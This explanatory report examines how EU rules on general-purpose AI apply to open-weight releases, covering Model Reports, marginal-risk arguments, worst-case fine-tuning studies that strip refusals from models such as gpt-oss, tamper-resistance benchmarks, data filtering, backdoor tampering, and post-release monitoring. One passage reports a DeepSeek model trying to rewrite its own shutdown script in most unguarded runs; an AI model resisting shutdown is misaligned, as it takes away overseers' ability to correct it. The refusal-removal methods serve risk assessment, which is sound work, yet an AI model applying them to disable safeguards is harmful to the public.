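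### The Model Report

The developer explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report has to cover:

- how the model works, how the developer expects people to use it, and which requests it should refuse
- why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margin is, and what would make that conclusion invalid
- the risk scenarios, estimates and evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
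- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports by external evaluators, or the reason there were none
- how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months
- any discovery that changes the wider risk picture, such as a much more efficient way to train models

The report must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers have fully elicited the model's abilities. This comparison matters especially for open weights, because if the risks are low with safeguards but high under full elicitation, the case for release depends on safeguards that users can remove. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between the two risk levels widens as models get larger.

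The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model reaches the market. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the developer is acting in good faith and has received an interim version. The interim version must contain the reasons for release and any changes to the wider risk picture, but it can leave out the full test results. This delay matters little for a closed model, but for an open-weight model it means the AI Office may first see the detailed evidence three weeks after people started downloading the files.

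### The "similarly safe or safer" route

A developer can avoid some of this work if its model is no more dangerous than one that already counts as safe. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model might qualify on harmful manipulation but not on cyber offence. Where the model qualifies, the developer needs no external evaluators for that risk, but must still identify the risks, run light benchmarks and justify the comparison in its Model Report.

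The older model must first qualify as a "safe reference model". Either it has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report, or it was on the market before the Code's publication, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates to 10 July 2025. The developer must also have enough information about the reference model, and there must be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

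The new model must then meet three conditions. It must not create a materially different risk scenario. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from small increases that don't materially affect the risk. And it must have no known differences from the reference model, for instance in design or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The pre-Code option is lenient because it requires no evidence that anyone assessed the older model to the same standard. It is becoming less useful, though, because a model that competes with the best systems of late 2026 will usually outscore any model from before July 2025. It suits a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold but is well behind the frontier.

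A developer might want to use its own older API-only model as the reference for a new model whose weights it plans to publish. Equal benchmark scores wouldn't be enough. The older model's safety may depend on filters and monitoring that the new one will lack, which is a known difference in safeguards. Publishing the weights also creates a new misuse scenario.

A rival's downloadable model would be a better match. The Code presumes that a developer knows enough about its own models. It presumes the same about another company's model if the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A download provides the weights but seldom the training data or full test results, so the developer would have to show that it knows enough about the rival's model and leave a wider safety margin for the missing information.

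A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that it is dangerous. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. By then the newer weights may have been public for a year.

### Does a release matter if similar weights are already public?

The marginal-risk argument is that a release should be judged by how much risk it adds. For example, if a developer's model can help with cyberattacks but a rival has already published equally capable weights, anyone who wants that help can already get it, so the new release seems to add little. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged in this way.

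The principle is sensible but easy to misapply. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined company policies that let a developer weaken its safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. They argue that the total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

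The first two conditions are easier to meet when both models are open-weight, since both models are public and free to download. The third is harder, because people can combine open models in ways that an API wouldn't allow, such as merging their weights. Hardware requirements matter too, because many more people can use the new model if it performs as well as the existing one but runs on one computer instead of eight. Accidents are likely to increase with the number of users, whatever other models exist.

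The choice of baseline can hide a growing risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares two baselines, a world without modern AI and one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which they use. If each of eight successive releases adds 10% to the risk of the one before, every release looks minor compared with its predecessor, but the risk has more than doubled by the eighth (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14). Williams and colleagues also warn of a race to the bottom, in which the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone else.

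Under the Code's security rules, a developer doesn't have to protect a model from theft if a more capable one is already available for download. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers can make the same comparison for safety. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code.

The Code is best read as allowing the comparison as evidence, but not as a substitute for the assessment. It lists the capabilities of other models among the background information a developer may gather, and that information can affect the developer's estimate of how much harm a release would cause. But the tiers depend on what the developer's own model can do. If that model reaches a dangerous tier, the developer still has to justify why the overall risk is acceptable, even if rival models reached the tier first.

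The argument is strongest when the new model is no easier to run than models with public weights and is clearly weaker than them in tests that fully elicit the capabilities of both. A developer whose model is slightly better, and who compares only published benchmark scores, has a weak case. The first developer to publish cannot rely on the argument at all. Tse and colleagues apply it well by varying the effort of the assessment, with the most intensive testing and an outside audit for open models that surpass the best closed ones. They also want developers to review the cumulative effect of successive releases.

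### Developers that haven't signed

Under Article 55(2), a developer that hasn't signed the Code of Practice must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the current paragraph, which still refers to an "approved" code even though the 2026 amendment ended formal approval. This mismatch should make little difference to signatories, since the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate.

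Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, all major developers of open-weight models, are not on the European Commission's list of signatories, though the Commission warns that new signatories may not appear immediately. The list does include Mistral AI, Google and OpenAI, which have all published some weights. xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

If Z.AI had to show compliance for a systemic-risk model, the framework it wrote with Concordia AI would be a good starting point. It calls for worst-case testing of modified weights, which the Code requires less explicitly. The framework relies on a companion document for loss of control, so Z.AI would still have to add an assessment of that risk. It would also have to explain any release without outside evaluators. The Commission doesn't have to insist on the Code's exact methods, but it would find it hard to accept an alternative that ignored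 one of the four compulsory risks.

### A worked example

Heron is a hypothetical language model with 60 billion active parameters. Its developer, which has signed the Code, plans to train it on 80 trillion tokens, using about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and to publish the weights on 1 September 2027. The developer notifies the Commission on 15 February, so its safety framework is due four weeks later, on 15 March.

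The developer opens a public call for external evaluators in May and gives them the trained model in late June, including a version without refusals. If it had opened the call in July, two periods of 20 business days would have used up all the time before release. The developer can't use the "similarly safe or safer" route, because Heron outscores its 2025 model on every relevant benchmark.

The framework scores each risk from 0 to 100, with the next dangerous tier starting at 50. For open releases, it adds a 10-point safety margin, so the fully elicited model must score below 40. A real assessment would use several tests for each risk.

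| Risk | Score with safeguards | Score when fully elicited | Acceptable for open release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 4 | 31 | Yes |
| Loss of control | 11 | 15 | Yes |
| Cyber offence | 12 | 46 | No |
| Harmful manipulation | 19 | 28 | Yes |

In the cyber tests, the evaluators fine-tuned Heron to stop refusing and gave it the tools a professional criminal team would use. Its score rose from 12 to 46, which is below the dangerous tier but within the safety margin just below it. Slightly better tools next year could raise the score to the dangerous tier.

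Some of the staff want to publish anyway, because a rival's public weights score 44 in the same tests. Heron's score differs by only two points, but Heron needs one server instead of the rival's four. The developer also set its margin to allow for attackers' future improvements, which the rival's release doesn't prevent. The developer could try removing material on software attacks from the training data, but that would require another training run and might make Heron worse at finding bugs for defenders.

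The developer decides not to publish the weights. After finding that jailbreaks raise the cyber score on the hosted service to only 21, it launches Heron through an API on 1 September, with filters and account monitoring. It states in its Model Report that this conclusion would no longer hold if the weights became public. If the developer later wants to publish the weights, it must repeat the assessment without counting the filters or the monitoring.

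## How can worst-case misuse of released weights be tested?

A developer can estimate the worst case by attacking its own model before anyone else has it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models OpenAI was about to release. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such an attacker could retrain a published model but couldn't build one as good from scratch.

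The researchers covered biology and cybersecurity, two of the three risk areas that OpenAI tracks. They left out the third, self-improvement (a model's ability to help build better AI), because they thought that gpt-oss was far from dangerous there and that fine-tuning was unlikely to change this.

OpenAI researchers first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants, to stop gpt-oss from refusing requests. Refusal rates fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. They kept a harder, professional set of challenges for the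 final test.

The table compares the fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, for biology only, with three open-weight models: Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
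|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is hard to look up | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 |
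| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

The written questions on biological threats show why testing the released version isn't enough. That version scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning, the model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

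Fine-tuning hardly improved the cyber results. The model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early. The researchers also tried other training methods and let the model choose among several next steps, but none of these changes added more than four percentage points.

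Repeated attempts could help an attacker more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone using their own computers to search public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would risk being noticed.

### How the results affected the release

Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models but did not significantly advance them. Their argument about absolute risk was that even the fine-tuned model was no more capable overall than o3, which was below the High level. Their argument about marginal risk was that other open models were already nearly as capable.

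The absolute argument is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned model roughly equalled o3, so the biology conclusion depends on how far below the High threshold o3 really was. By then, OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some had margins of error of several points.

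To argue that gpt-oss added little risk beyond existing models, the researchers fine-tuned only their own model and tested its rivals largely as published. They acknowledge that this understates what an attacker could do with the rivals. The comparison is cautious because it probably exaggerates how much risk gpt-oss added. But it also means the models already in circulation were more dangerous than their scores suggested, so a small increase in risk is less reassuring than it sounds.

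The gpt-oss study's cyber finding may not apply to newer models such as GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai held back for two weeks because of its hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai started from a different model and may have used far more training, so the two results don't conflict. They suggest that specialised cyber training achieves more once a model can work reliably as an agent, which gpt-oss could not. A developer in late 2026 therefore has to repeat the experiment on its own model and can't cite the gpt-oss study as evidence that fine-tuning adds little cyber risk.

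### Can training make refusals permanent?

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's refusals survive fine-tuning. If it worked, the model's worst-case behavior would be much closer to its behavior as released. In one version, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights until the simulated attack fails.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five that already had such defences. They modified the models in nine ways, some malicious and some innocent. For each model and type of modification, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

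Every model could be made to score above 0.74 while keeping at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test. In a smaller trial with larger models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93. Benign fine-tuning also made models more likely to answer harmful requests, so a company that adapts a model for ordinary work can weaken its safeguards by accident.

The limit on lost ability makes these results more realistic. Without it, the most harmful version of one model scored 18% on the general test, down from 59%. A model that complies with every request but has lost most of its knowledge is of little use to an attacker, so a test that counted only refusals would have overstated the danger.

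The best-known defence, a 2024 method called TAR, lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on the general test before anyone attacked it, compared with 45% for the undefended original. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

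The same defence can appear to work very well or not at all, depending on the attack used to test it. Booster, a carefully tuned defence, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a short attack with few harmful examples, but the score was at least 0.82 against a full-strength attack. A team that tried only the short attack could honestly report near-complete success, which helps explain why so many published defences fail when other teams test them.

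*TamperBench* measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, which is different from whether it can provide useful help. A small model may comply with a request for help with a weapon without giving any useful information. For a frontier model, ability matters more because refusals are so easy to remove.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Filtering the training data has held up better than trying to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading unlearning methods.

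In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on an unfiltered set of 550 billion tokens and others on a filtered set of the same size. The filter used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological threats. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A gentler version also used a small AI model to keep flagged but harmless documents in the last stage of training.

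A model that always picked the longest answer would score 46% on the public multiple-choice test the researchers started from. To better measure what the models knew, they dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology text, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning better than models with safeguards added after training, by more than a factor of ten, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly undid the best of the safeguards added after training but didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

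This attack was thorough by academic standards, but it took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or 34 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $5 per chip-hour, that cost about $170. The attacker in OpenAI's study, with a million-dollar budget, could spend almost 6,000 times as much. The experiment therefore shows that filtering defeats a cheap attack on a fairly small model, but not whether it would defeat a well-funded attack on a large one.

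The researchers measured how far information in the prompt undoes filtering by writing 1,000 questions and giving the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models answered well. Adding "circuit breaking", which trains a model to scramble its own processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

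O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little, because an attacker who can find the right text could read it themselves. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for an agent that can search hundreds of papers, compare methods and troubleshoot an experiment. Current open models are much better at such work than the ones in this study.

### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

To judge how filtering biology data affected gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same filtering. After they removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

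The two studies filtered training data to very different extents. OpenAI reused an existing filter for dangerous content and cut several biology datasets by about half, so gpt-oss was still trained on plenty of biology. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a whole area of knowledge. Casper and colleagues see a similar pattern across the research, in which filtering works best for entire scientific or technical fields and poorly for narrow topics or general behaviour such as toxicity. A developer may therefore have to remove some useful biology from the training data to get a durable safeguard.

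Studies from 2026 measure durability by how hard it is to recover what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. In their largest models, filtering slowed learning of the subject 7,000-fold, measured in compute, and the effect grew with model size. That trend is encouraging, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

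Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering the training data by also suppressing medical knowledge during training. For a one-billion-parameter model to catch up with an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

Estimates of the resources needed to restore a capability are more useful to a developer than a pass or fail result, because the developer can compare them with the resources of the attacker it has in mind. If restoring a capability takes 20 times as much specialist text, that could stop an amateur, but a state laboratory might already have the text.

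Measuring the benefit of data filtering requires an unfiltered copy of the same model for comparison. The developers of Evo 2, a genetic model, left certain viral genomes out of its training data, and other researchers later improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so it is hard to tell how much protection the filter gave. The study compared protein models of several sizes, trained with different levels of filtering, to measure how much effort it took to recover the filtered abilities relative to an unfiltered baseline. A frontier developer can do this with small models, but is unlikely to pay for a second full training run just for comparison.

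The same paper describes an alternative that could suit companies with both open and hosted products. The developer trains the model to store dangerous knowledge in a small group of parameters, then deletes those parameters before release. It could publish the reduced model and keep the full one for trusted users.

### Government tests of Chinese models

Government institutes in the US and Britain tested several leading Chinese open-weight models in 2026. The tests were independent of the developers, but they mostly covered the models as published, without malicious fine-tuning.

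The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model about six months older. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

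CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it used only prompt-based attacks and did not test a version without refusals. The capability scores are therefore more useful than the safeguard results for assessing an open release, though they may also be too low if refusals or weak tools limited the model's performance.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied how long defenders have before the hacking abilities of closed models become freely available. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months in most of its 2025 tests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a longer gap for the DeepSeek model, but CAISI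 measured overall ability rather than cyber skills alone.

AISI also found the open models cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Worst-case estimates should account for low prices because an attacker can try many more times. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

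UK AISI and CAISI had a chance to test Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot AI launched the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July.

On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 exploit-building tasks, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so in about 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

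The averages don't show that Kimi K3 completed the entire network attack in one of its ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. If each new attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tried 22 times would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts are too few to establish the true rate, and the simulated network had no defenders. Still, assessors of published weights should consider the best result over many attempts, because no developer can cut off a user who keeps trying.

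UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model. They reported no fine-tuning. Four days would have left the company little time to act on a worrying result. Such joint testing would be far more useful if it began weeks earlier and included direct access to the weights.

In an independent test, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The 40% figure is the relevant one for people who download the weights. About a week later, on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for releasing weights. The company will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. To estimate the worst case, it would first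 need to fine-tune its own model, as OpenAI did.

### How long does a worst-case estimate last?

The result of malicious fine-tuning is the best score that one team reached with a certain amount of data, computing power and skill. Researchers often call it an upper bound on what attackers can achieve, but it is an upper bound only for attackers who have no more of these resources than the testers had, and a lower bound for those who have more.

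Testing may understate what attackers could achieve, for several reasons. Wallace and colleagues note that their training dataset was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other researchers had obtained better results by having several agents divide up the work. They also did not try to restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker could make any of these changes today, and later attackers could also use stronger models to generate training data.

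Small improvements in tools are enough to turn a narrow pass into a fail. Heron, the hypothetical model in the earlier example, scored four points below the dangerous tier for cyber offence. If better tools let attackers raise its score by three points a year, it would reach that tier in 16 months.

Developers can make their estimates more informative by testing at several levels of effort. If the score stops rising well before the budget runs out, more of the same effort probably won't help an attacker much. If it is still rising at the end, the testers haven't found the limit. In the gpt-oss study, taking the most popular answer from many runs did not improve the biology scores, but the share of hacking challenges solved kept growing with the number of attempts. A developer following the Code, which ties elicitation to what relevant attackers could do, should therefore report the budget,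 data and tools behind each score.

None of these experiments compares a pre-release estimate with what people later did with the same weights. gpt-oss would be a good candidate because it has been public for 16 months, and Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads a month. Researchers could collect the strongest modified versions and run OpenAI's original tests on them. A version that beat OpenAI's own fine-tuned model would show that the estimate was too low. Even if none did, the estimate might still be too low, because the most capable attackers have no reason to publish their versions.

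## Which duties continue after release?

Publishing a model's weights ends only one safety duty, protecting those weights from theft. The developer must still evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. It will usually know much less about how people use the model than a developer that runs its model on its own servers.

### The lifecycle rule

Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and mitigate risk throughout the model's lifecycle. The European Commission considers that the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities from a large amount of data. Smaller experimental runs before it don't count. The lifecycle then covers the provider's further work on the model, the model's time on the market and its use.

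The word "lifecycle" appears in the Act's recitals but not in Article 55, which gives a developer only a weak argument that its duties stop when it publishes the weights. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from the use of a model, and most use happens after release. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events for providers* also calls for a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, and does not limit this to the provider's own use.

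In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald and colleagues set out a procedure for following the rule. After the full assessment before release, a signatory runs lighter tests at chosen points, monitors the model and takes account of serious incidents. If any of these reveals a problem, the signatory assesses the model in more depth, but it doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still valid.

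The table shows what happens to each duty of a systemic-risk provider once the weights are public. It follows the Code where the Act is less specific.

| Duty | After the weights are public | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities and product builders | Continues | The provider must keep it up to date throughout the lifecycle |
| Copyright policy | Continues | It applies to any further training |
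| Training summary | Continues | The AI Office's template governs when the provider must update it |
| Evaluating the model | Continues | The developer still has the weights and can test them |
| Assessing systemic risks, including monitoring | Continues with less information | Most use happens on other people's machines |
| Mitigating systemic risks | Continues | The duty remains, though the developer can no longer change existing copies |
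| Tracking and reporting serious incidents | Continues with less information | The developer has no logs from downloaded copies |
| Protecting the published weights from theft | Ends | Anyone can already download them |
| Protecting unreleased versions | Continues | A thief could still gain something new |
| Updating the Model Report and safety framework | Continues with less information | Updates depend partly on what monitoring finds |

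### Security protection ends at publication

Under Commitment 6 of the Code, a signatory must protect a model until the model's parameters are publicly available for download or the signatory has securely deleted them. Article 55(1)(d) sets no end date, but Recital 115 calls for protection throughout the model's lifecycle only "if appropriate", which supports the Code's approach.

The duty to protect a model ends only for the versions the developer has published. The Code's glossary lets "model" mean a particular version where the context requires it, so a developer that publishes one version and keeps a more capable one for its own service must go on protecting the more capable one. In a staged release, vetted partners may have access for weeks before the public does, and the duty continues during that time.

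Tampering is a harder case. Someone could break into the developer's repository account and replace the official files with a version that contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase. Casper and colleagues warn that complex supply chains make it easier for a single actor to introduce such harmful behaviour. Read literally, Commitment 6 no longer applies at that point, but Article 55(1)(d) still requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure. A careful developer would keep securing its download accounts and publish checksums, short codes that let users check that a file is unaltered.

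Commitment 6 exempts even an unreleased model if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of a model that anyone can download, but the Code doesn't define "inferior". Suppose an unreleased model is worse than a downloadable one at biology and general reasoning but better at hacking. The exemption shouldn't apply, because someone who stole the model would gain hacking ability that the downloadable one doesn't offer. Comparing each dangerous capability separately would therefore better serve the Code's purpose.

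Under the exemption, when one company publishes a strong model, every other signatory can stop applying Commitment 6 to its weaker models, even closed ones.

### Monitoring a model that other people run

Post-market monitoring should reveal whether a risk has become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Signatories must also use their best efforts to gather information for their forecasts of when they will have a more dangerous model. Measure 3.5 of the Code lists 11 example methods. Signatories must consider these methods but don't have to use all of them.

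| Method | Does it work for copies the developer doesn't host? |
|---|---|
| User feedback, anonymous reporting channels and incident forms | Yes, if people know about them |
| Bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws | Yes |
| Community evaluations and public leaderboards | Yes |
| Frequent discussions with affected groups | Yes |
| Watching code repositories, known malware, public forums and social media | Yes, for activity that leaves public traces |
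| Supporting outside research | Yes |
| Collecting information on breaches of use restrictions | Only if the licence contains restrictions |
| Logging and analysing inputs and outputs | No |
| Monitoring features that outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning | The Code's example excludes downloadable models |

Eight of the 11 methods therefore work even if the developer does not host the model. But in 2025, when the Code was still a draft, De Gregorio argued that its monitoring measure did not address the risks of published weights, because users can run the model independently. The developer does lose access to logs of that use, which are the most informative source, but can still learn a good deal from malware samples, forums and bug reports. These methods work best for flaws and careless misuse, and are poor at finding a capable criminal who discusses the model with nobody.

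Breaches of use restrictions are a useful source of information only if the licence contains such restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that permissive open-source licences grant such broad rights that they leave little room for use restrictions. A systemic-risk model doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption anyway, so its developer loses no legal benefit by adding a ban on dangerous uses. The ban won't stop criminals, but it defines a breach that other people can report.

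If the developer also runs the model in its own chatbot or API, the Code requires monitoring there too. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of comparable hosted models to infer how people misuse downloaded ones. Abuse of hosted models shows what kinds of misuse people attempt, but it probably understates the worst cases, because people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to run their own copy.

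The AI Office has encouraged signatories to study real-world use. It discussed the subject on 17 July 2026 at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, which it set up that February to help signatories apply the Code consistently, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office presented ways in which analysing use after deployment can support monitoring and risk assessment. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* adds that this information could complement evaluations carried out before release.

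Neither account mentions open-weight models, and the advice is much easier to follow if a company hosts its own model. Mistral AI, for example, can analyse requests to its own servers but not requests to a customer's servers. It could ask cloud companies that host its models for usage summaries that exclude the text of individual conversations. The Code indirectly supports this, since signatories recognise that cooperation with other companies may involve agreements to share information about risk.

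### What download counts and family trees reveal

Public repositories give the developer some idea of how far a model has spread. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks open language models with a program that has recorded Hugging Face's public download totals every day since July 2025. It also counts derivatives (modified versions that others upload) using a tag in which the uploader names the original model. Any developer could do the same for its own model with little effort.

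These figures are easy to misread. A "download" is any request for the model's files, including automated ones, so one company's servers may generate thousands. Copies passed on privately are not counted. Uploaders fill in the derivative tag themselves, and someone who has modified a model for crime has no reason to do so.

Hosting platforms have better data on model adoption than developers do. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal, deduplicated download history back to June 2020 because the public figures are less precise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that companies hosting models for download or use could publish periodic reports on adoption. Such reports would help open-weight developers a lot, but Article 55 puts the monitoring duty on the provider and doesn't require a repository to supply data.

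Public derivatives are also valuable because the developer can download and test them. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Testing these models lets the developer check its worst-case estimate without knowing who uses them or why.

If the uploader hides a model's origin, researchers can sometimes work it out by comparing weights. Comparing two models takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing how all the models on a platform the size of Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons with current methods. A developer looking only for descendants of its own model needs fewer comparisons, but existing methods work poorly on models merged from several parents or trained on the original's outputs.

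An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) on technical safeguards notes that open-weight models also circulate outside mainstream platforms, through channels such as dark-web forums. It cautions that overly broad monitoring could amount to surveillance of legitimate research, so a developer shouldn't try to identify everyone who downloads or discusses its model.

### Why watermarks reveal little

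A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. In a common method, the software uses a secret key to select a set of tokens (words or parts of words) at each step and makes them slightly more likely to appear. A detector later checks whether a text contains more of these tokens than chance would explain. This works on a hosted service because the company controls the software that picks each token, but someone running a downloaded model can use software that leaves the watermark out.

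Researchers have therefore tried building the pattern into the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) tested these watermarks against four common modifications: fine-tuning, merging models, removing some of the weights, and storing the weights at lower precision so that they run on cheaper hardware. Most of the watermarks survived some of these changes, but none survived all four. The paper cites almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads, as evidence of how often people share edited versions.

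Newer watermarking methods are better. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) alters only a model's final layer, which converts its internal calculations into a score for each possible next word. In tests on two 7-billion-parameter models, the detector caught at least 99% of watermarked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of others. The watermark is harder to remove by fine-tuning than earlier ones, although fine-tuning still weakens it. The developer must keep the original final layer secret, so the method can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) addresses the risk that merging a model with another will accidentally erase its watermark.

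Even a detector this accurate has limited value for monitoring. Suppose a developer scans 100,000 forum posts, of which 1,000 came from its model. The detector flags 990 of those, but it also flags 990 of the other 99,000, so half of the flagged posts are false alarms. The real error rate could be higher, because Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that their score for unmarked text varies with the text's source. A correct match also shows only that the model wrote the text, not who ran it or what instructions they gave.

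Watermarks can still help estimate how widely a model's output spreads among people who do not try to hide it. They are weak evidence about deliberate misuse, which matters more for most systemic risks.

### Open weights make outside testing easier

Signatories must also give enough independent external evaluators free access to the model after release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for the risk in question. This access must cover the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before an answer) where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can provide access through an API, on suitable hardware or by publishing the weights.

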